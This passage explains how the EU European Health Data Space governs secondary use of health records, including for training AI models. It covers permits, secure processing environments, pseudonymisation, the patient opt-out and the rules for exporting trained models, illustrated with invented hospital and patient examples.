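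Each holder must describe its datasets for a public catalogue and check the descriptions every year. Once an authority approves a request to use the data, the holder must supply them within three months, or six in justified cases, and risks a fine for each day of delay. This is a large change from Spanish law, which generally lets hospitals decide whether to share their records for research. A hospital that turned down a company's proposal could later have to supply the same reports through the EHDS.

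### Permitted and forbidden purposes

Article 53 reserves three purposes for public bodies and those working for them: protecting public health, making policy and producing official statistics. Anyone may apply to use data for teaching, scientific research or improving care. Research must contribute to public health or to the assessment of health technologies, or ensure high standards of quality and safety in care, medicines or devices. It must also aim to benefit people such as patients and health professionals. Research that meets these conditions includes product development and the "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms".

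This wording is more favourable to companies than the EDPB's six factors. The hypothetical software company that wants to build a summarising product would probably fail several of those factors, but it could argue that it is developing a product that makes care safer. DG SANTE says that companies can do research under the EHDS and that the concept of research is as broad there as in the GDPR. However, the EDPB interprets the GDPR's concept more narrowly than the company would like, and DG SANTE's answers are not binding. The company may have a second argument, because Recital 52 refers to the safeguards for several Article 9 exceptions, not only the one for research. No court has tested either argument.

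Article 54 forbids certain uses whatever purpose the applicant gives. Nobody may use the data to make decisions that harm the people concerned, to set insurance premiums or loan conditions, to choose whom to offer a job, or to advertise. The article also bans developing harmful products and activities that conflict with national ethical rules. Recital 62 makes an exception for ethical rules about consent, which a member state could otherwise use to bring back the consent requirement that the regulation removed.

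### From application to permit

Each member state has to designate at least one health data access body, a public authority that decides who may use the data. For the lung-disease project, the procedure would be as follows:

1. **Application.** The hospital finds suitable datasets in the catalogue. It explains the intended use and its benefits, names everyone who would see the data, and describes its safeguards and the computing power it needs.
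2. **Decision.** The access body has three months from receiving a complete application, and can extend this by another three. It checks the purpose, the need for the data, the applicant's expertise and its legal ground under Article 6 GDPR, and the ethics assessment if national law requires one.
3. **Delivery.** If the access body grants a data permit, it asks the hospitals for the data. They have three months, or up to six.
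4. **Access.** The access body prepares the data and makes them available within two months, unless it sets a longer period.

The deadlines add up to eight months without extensions and fourteen with them. Member states can also designate experienced institutions as "trusted health data holders", which assess applications for their own data and recommend a decision to the access body. A decision under this procedure, labelled "simplified" in the regulation, can take four months, one more than the ordinary deadline. The procedure's main benefit is less work for the access body.

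The EHDS sets the same list of purposes and the same deadlines for Spain, France and Germany, and the hospital can submit a single application for data in all three. The access body in each country still makes its own decision. It may recognise a permit issued by another country's body, but it does not have to. Ethics rules also remain national, so the hospital could receive the German data and be refused the French data.

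An applicant who needs only statistics can make a health data request instead. Before spending months on a full application, the hospital could ask how many patients in each country have the disease. It would receive anonymous statistics without seeing the records.

### Work inside a secure processing environment

A permit lets the hospital's researchers log in to a secure processing environment, a closed computer system that the access body or a trusted holder provides. It does not entitle the hospital to a copy of the data. Only people named in the permit may enter, each with their own account, and the system keeps access logs for at least a year. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once by up to ten more. The data must be deleted from the environment within six months after the permit expires.

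Researchers can download only non-personal data, and the access body must review their download requests. They must publish their results in anonymous form within 18 months of finishing, though the access body can allow more time.

Training a language model needs graphics cards, which an environment designed for statistics may not have, so a hospital with a valid permit to train a model could still be unable to do so. TEHDAS2, a joint project of member states that prepares guidance on the EHDS, has published a non-binding specification for these environments, which recommends fostering a market of specialised ones for different uses.

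### Anonymised unless the project needs more

Article 66 makes anonymised data the default. An applicant can receive pseudonymised data only by showing that anonymised data would not serve the purpose. This should not be difficult for the lung-disease model, because the project needs detailed records of very unusual patients, and these are among the hardest to anonymise.

Either the hospitals or the access body can pseudonymise the data, but DG SANTE places ultimate responsibility on the access body. In one of its examples, patients have two procedures in different hospitals. The hospitals may have to send the access body an identifier, possibly hashed, so that it can link each patient's two records. The researchers then learn that the two records concern the same person but do not receive the identifier.

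Only the access body or a trusted third party may hold the information needed to reverse the coding. Hospitals that take part in the research can still compare coded reports with the originals, so the access body could authorise only researchers who cannot open the originals.

Software that removes names can also miss some of them in free text. Recital 72 calls for state-of-the-art methods that prevent re-identification "to the maximum extent possible", which resembles the lenient reading of Spain's clause (d). An access body that prepares reports from dozens of hospitals will need to test its software on each hospital's documents, and two months is a short time to do so.

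### Does the ban on re-identification make the data anonymous?

Article 61(3) forbids users to re-identify patients or try to. Violators can be fined up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is more. The access body can also revoke the permit and exclude the user from the EHDS for up to five years.

A user could argue that these rules make pseudonymised data anonymous for that user. Under the CJEU's test, a means of identification that the law prohibits does not normally count, and the ban on re-identification is backed by large fines and access logs. The user also has no key and no right to demand one. Deloitte was in a similar position in *EDPS v SRB*, except that it was not subject to fines under a comparable statute.

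The structure of the regulation suggests that the ban on re-identification does not make every pseudonymised file anonymous. Article 74 treats the user as the controller of personal data in the secure processing environment, and Article 67(4) requires anyone who applies for pseudonymised data to explain how the processing would comply with the GDPR. If the ban did make every such file anonymous, the file would be non-personal data, and a user could ask to download it, removing it from the environment whose restrictions had helped to make it anonymous.

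The user can reply that the regulation takes its definition of personal data from the GDPR, so calling someone a controller of personal data cannot turn anonymous data into personal data. A file of undated blood values might be anonymous for a user who has no way of finding out whose they are. The access body would still have to consider who could receive the file before allowing a download.

The argument that the data are anonymous fails for discharge reports. A lung specialist who has read about the care-home fire could recognise the nurse by accident, which no ban on re-identification can prevent. Users of clinical text should therefore assume that they are processing personal data. This adds fairly little burden, because they have to follow the permit and use the secure processing environment anyway.

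### The patient's right to opt out

Under Article 71, patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can later change their minds. The right applies only to the EHDS, so opting out would not remove the nurse's report from a study that the hospital runs separately under Spanish law.

The opt-out also applies only to permits granted afterwards. In DG SANTE's example, someone opts out ten days after an access body has issued a permit, and their data stay in the environment. DG SANTE argues that removing them would change the results and prevent others from checking the analysis. But a permit can last ten years, or twenty with an extension, so the nurse's report could remain in use long after she opted out.

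A holder that cannot tell which records belong to a patient does not have to collect more information to find them. DG SANTE gives the example of a registry entry that contains only a rare disease, an age group and a municipality. The access body may be able to use other information to remove the entry, but if it cannot, the patient's data go to the researchers. The patients whose neighbours could most easily recognise them from such an entry could therefore be unable to have it removed.

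The invented hospital has the nurse's name, so it can leave out her own report. Her sister's report is harder because it may mention that the nurse has the same disease, and the hospital would have to find and remove that sentence.

Member states may let a public body with public-health tasks, or an organisation acting for a public authority, obtain the data of people who opted out if it cannot get equivalent data in time by other means. The data must be used either for a purpose reserved for public bodies or for research for important reasons of public interest. Recital 54 mentions rare diseases as an example of such research. In a country that allows this exception, the nurse might be unable to keep her data out of a public study of her own disease, although she could keep them from a company not acting for a public authority.

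### Opting out or asking for consent

Supporters of requiring consent argue that patients tell doctors things in confidence, and that someone who has never heard of the EHDS has not agreed to anything by failing to object. People who are ill, elderly or unfamiliar with the language are less likely to learn that they can opt out. The regulation also does not require member states to let patients choose who uses their records, so a patient who would help a university but not a drug company may have to accept both or refuse both.

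The main argument for an opt-out is that it leaves fewer patients out of the data than a consent rule does. In the earlier example, asking for consent reduced complicated stays from 20% of the hospital's collection to 9%. If instead 3% of patients with simple stays and 6% of those with complicated stays opted out, the hospital would keep 77,600 simple reports and 18,800 complicated ones, and complicated stays would still make up 19.5%. These rates are also invented, but an opt-out does keep the records of patients who never respond, which a consent rule would exclude.

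An opt-out can still leave AI models with less training data on particular groups. People with HIV or a psychiatric illness, for example, may opt out more often because they have more to fear from a leak. Patients could also opt out quickly if they distrust the scheme, so informing them well helps researchers too.

For research on severe or rare illness, the opt-out seems the better rule, provided that patients hear about it and can easily refuse. The case for it is weaker for a commercial product that could use records from a smaller group of volunteers. The Commission must evaluate how the opt-out affects research, public health and fundamental rights by March 2033, four years after the first permits become possible.

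### Whether a trained model may leave

Access bodies must report how many AI applications result from the EHDS, so the European Parliament and Council evidently expected AI developed through it to reach patients. But the regulation contains no special rule for exporting models. Under the general rule in Article 73(2), users can export a model only if it contains no personal data.

A model fine-tuned on whole discharge reports would often fail that test. The access body would need the results of leakage tests and details of the training method, and would have to consider everyone who might use the model later. A reviewer can check a table of averages in minutes but can't assess a model just by looking at its several billion weights. Access bodies will probably have to require applicants to plan leakage tests before training, and may need to run some themselves.

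A careless export could also be expensive, because extracting personal data from the environment carries the same maximum fine as re-identifying someone, and the access body may take negligence into account. A company that discovers after the download that its model can reproduce a patient's report would have a serious problem even if the access body had approved the download.

Keeping the model inside the environment is safer, but doctors elsewhere could not use it on their wards. Only people named in the permit can enter the environment, and a model that contains patients' data would presumably have to be deleted with the other data when the permit expires.

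The export rule also applies to federated learning. If environments in Spain, France and Germany each sent updated weights to a central server in each of 50 rounds, the access bodies would have to assess 150 transfers. A simpler option, under Article 75(9), is for the Commission to provide one environment for data from several countries. Researchers could then train the model there and request a single review at the end.

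The lung-disease project might do best to train a small classifier with patient-level differential privacy and export only the classifier. A classifier that returns a probability of disease reveals less about the patients it was trained on than a model that writes text. But with so few patients, the noise added for privacy might make the classifier useless, so the hospital should test this on artificial data before it applies for access.

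### Dates and preparations

The regulation entered into force in March 2025, but its duties begin in stages.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | General application of the regulation; deadline for naming access bodies and adopting the main technical rules |
| 26 March 2029 | Secondary use of most data, including electronic health records |
| 26 March 2031 | Secondary use of genetic and other molecular data, clinical trials, research cohorts, and social and behavioural factors |
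| 26 March 2035 | Possible participation of non-EU countries in the cross-border network |

Researchers can apply for discharge reports from 2029, because the reports form part of electronic health records, although patients' new right to see them online doesn't start until 2031. Researchers would have to wait until 2031 for any genetic results in the reports.

The Commission sets the technical rules through implementing acts. It adopted the one on dataset descriptions on 18 September 2026, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/2098* (2026). The act prescribes a common format, HealthDCAT-AP, so that one search can cover catalogues from different countries. The Commission also published a draft on the cross-border network, HealthData@EU, and took comments until 29 September, according to Europalov's *(Under forberedelse) Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning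 (EU) …/… om HealthData@EU* (2026). Templates for applications and permits, and binding requirements for secure processing environments, are due by 26 March 2027. The requirements matter most to AI developers because they will cover the tools available to users.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/771* of 7 April 2026 sets out how the EHDS Board, in which member states will coordinate their practice, is to work. TEHDAS2 has produced guidance for access bodies, including a guideline on the opt-out that EP PerMed, a European partnership for personalised medicine, lists among its results. This guidance is not binding, so access bodies could still treat similar applications differently.

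Germany plans to give the coordinating role to its federal medicines institute, BfArM, according to MyBusinessFuture. Spain has until 26 March 2027 to tell the Commission which body or bodies will decide on applications there. In early December 2026, the government that must meet this deadline had not yet taken office.
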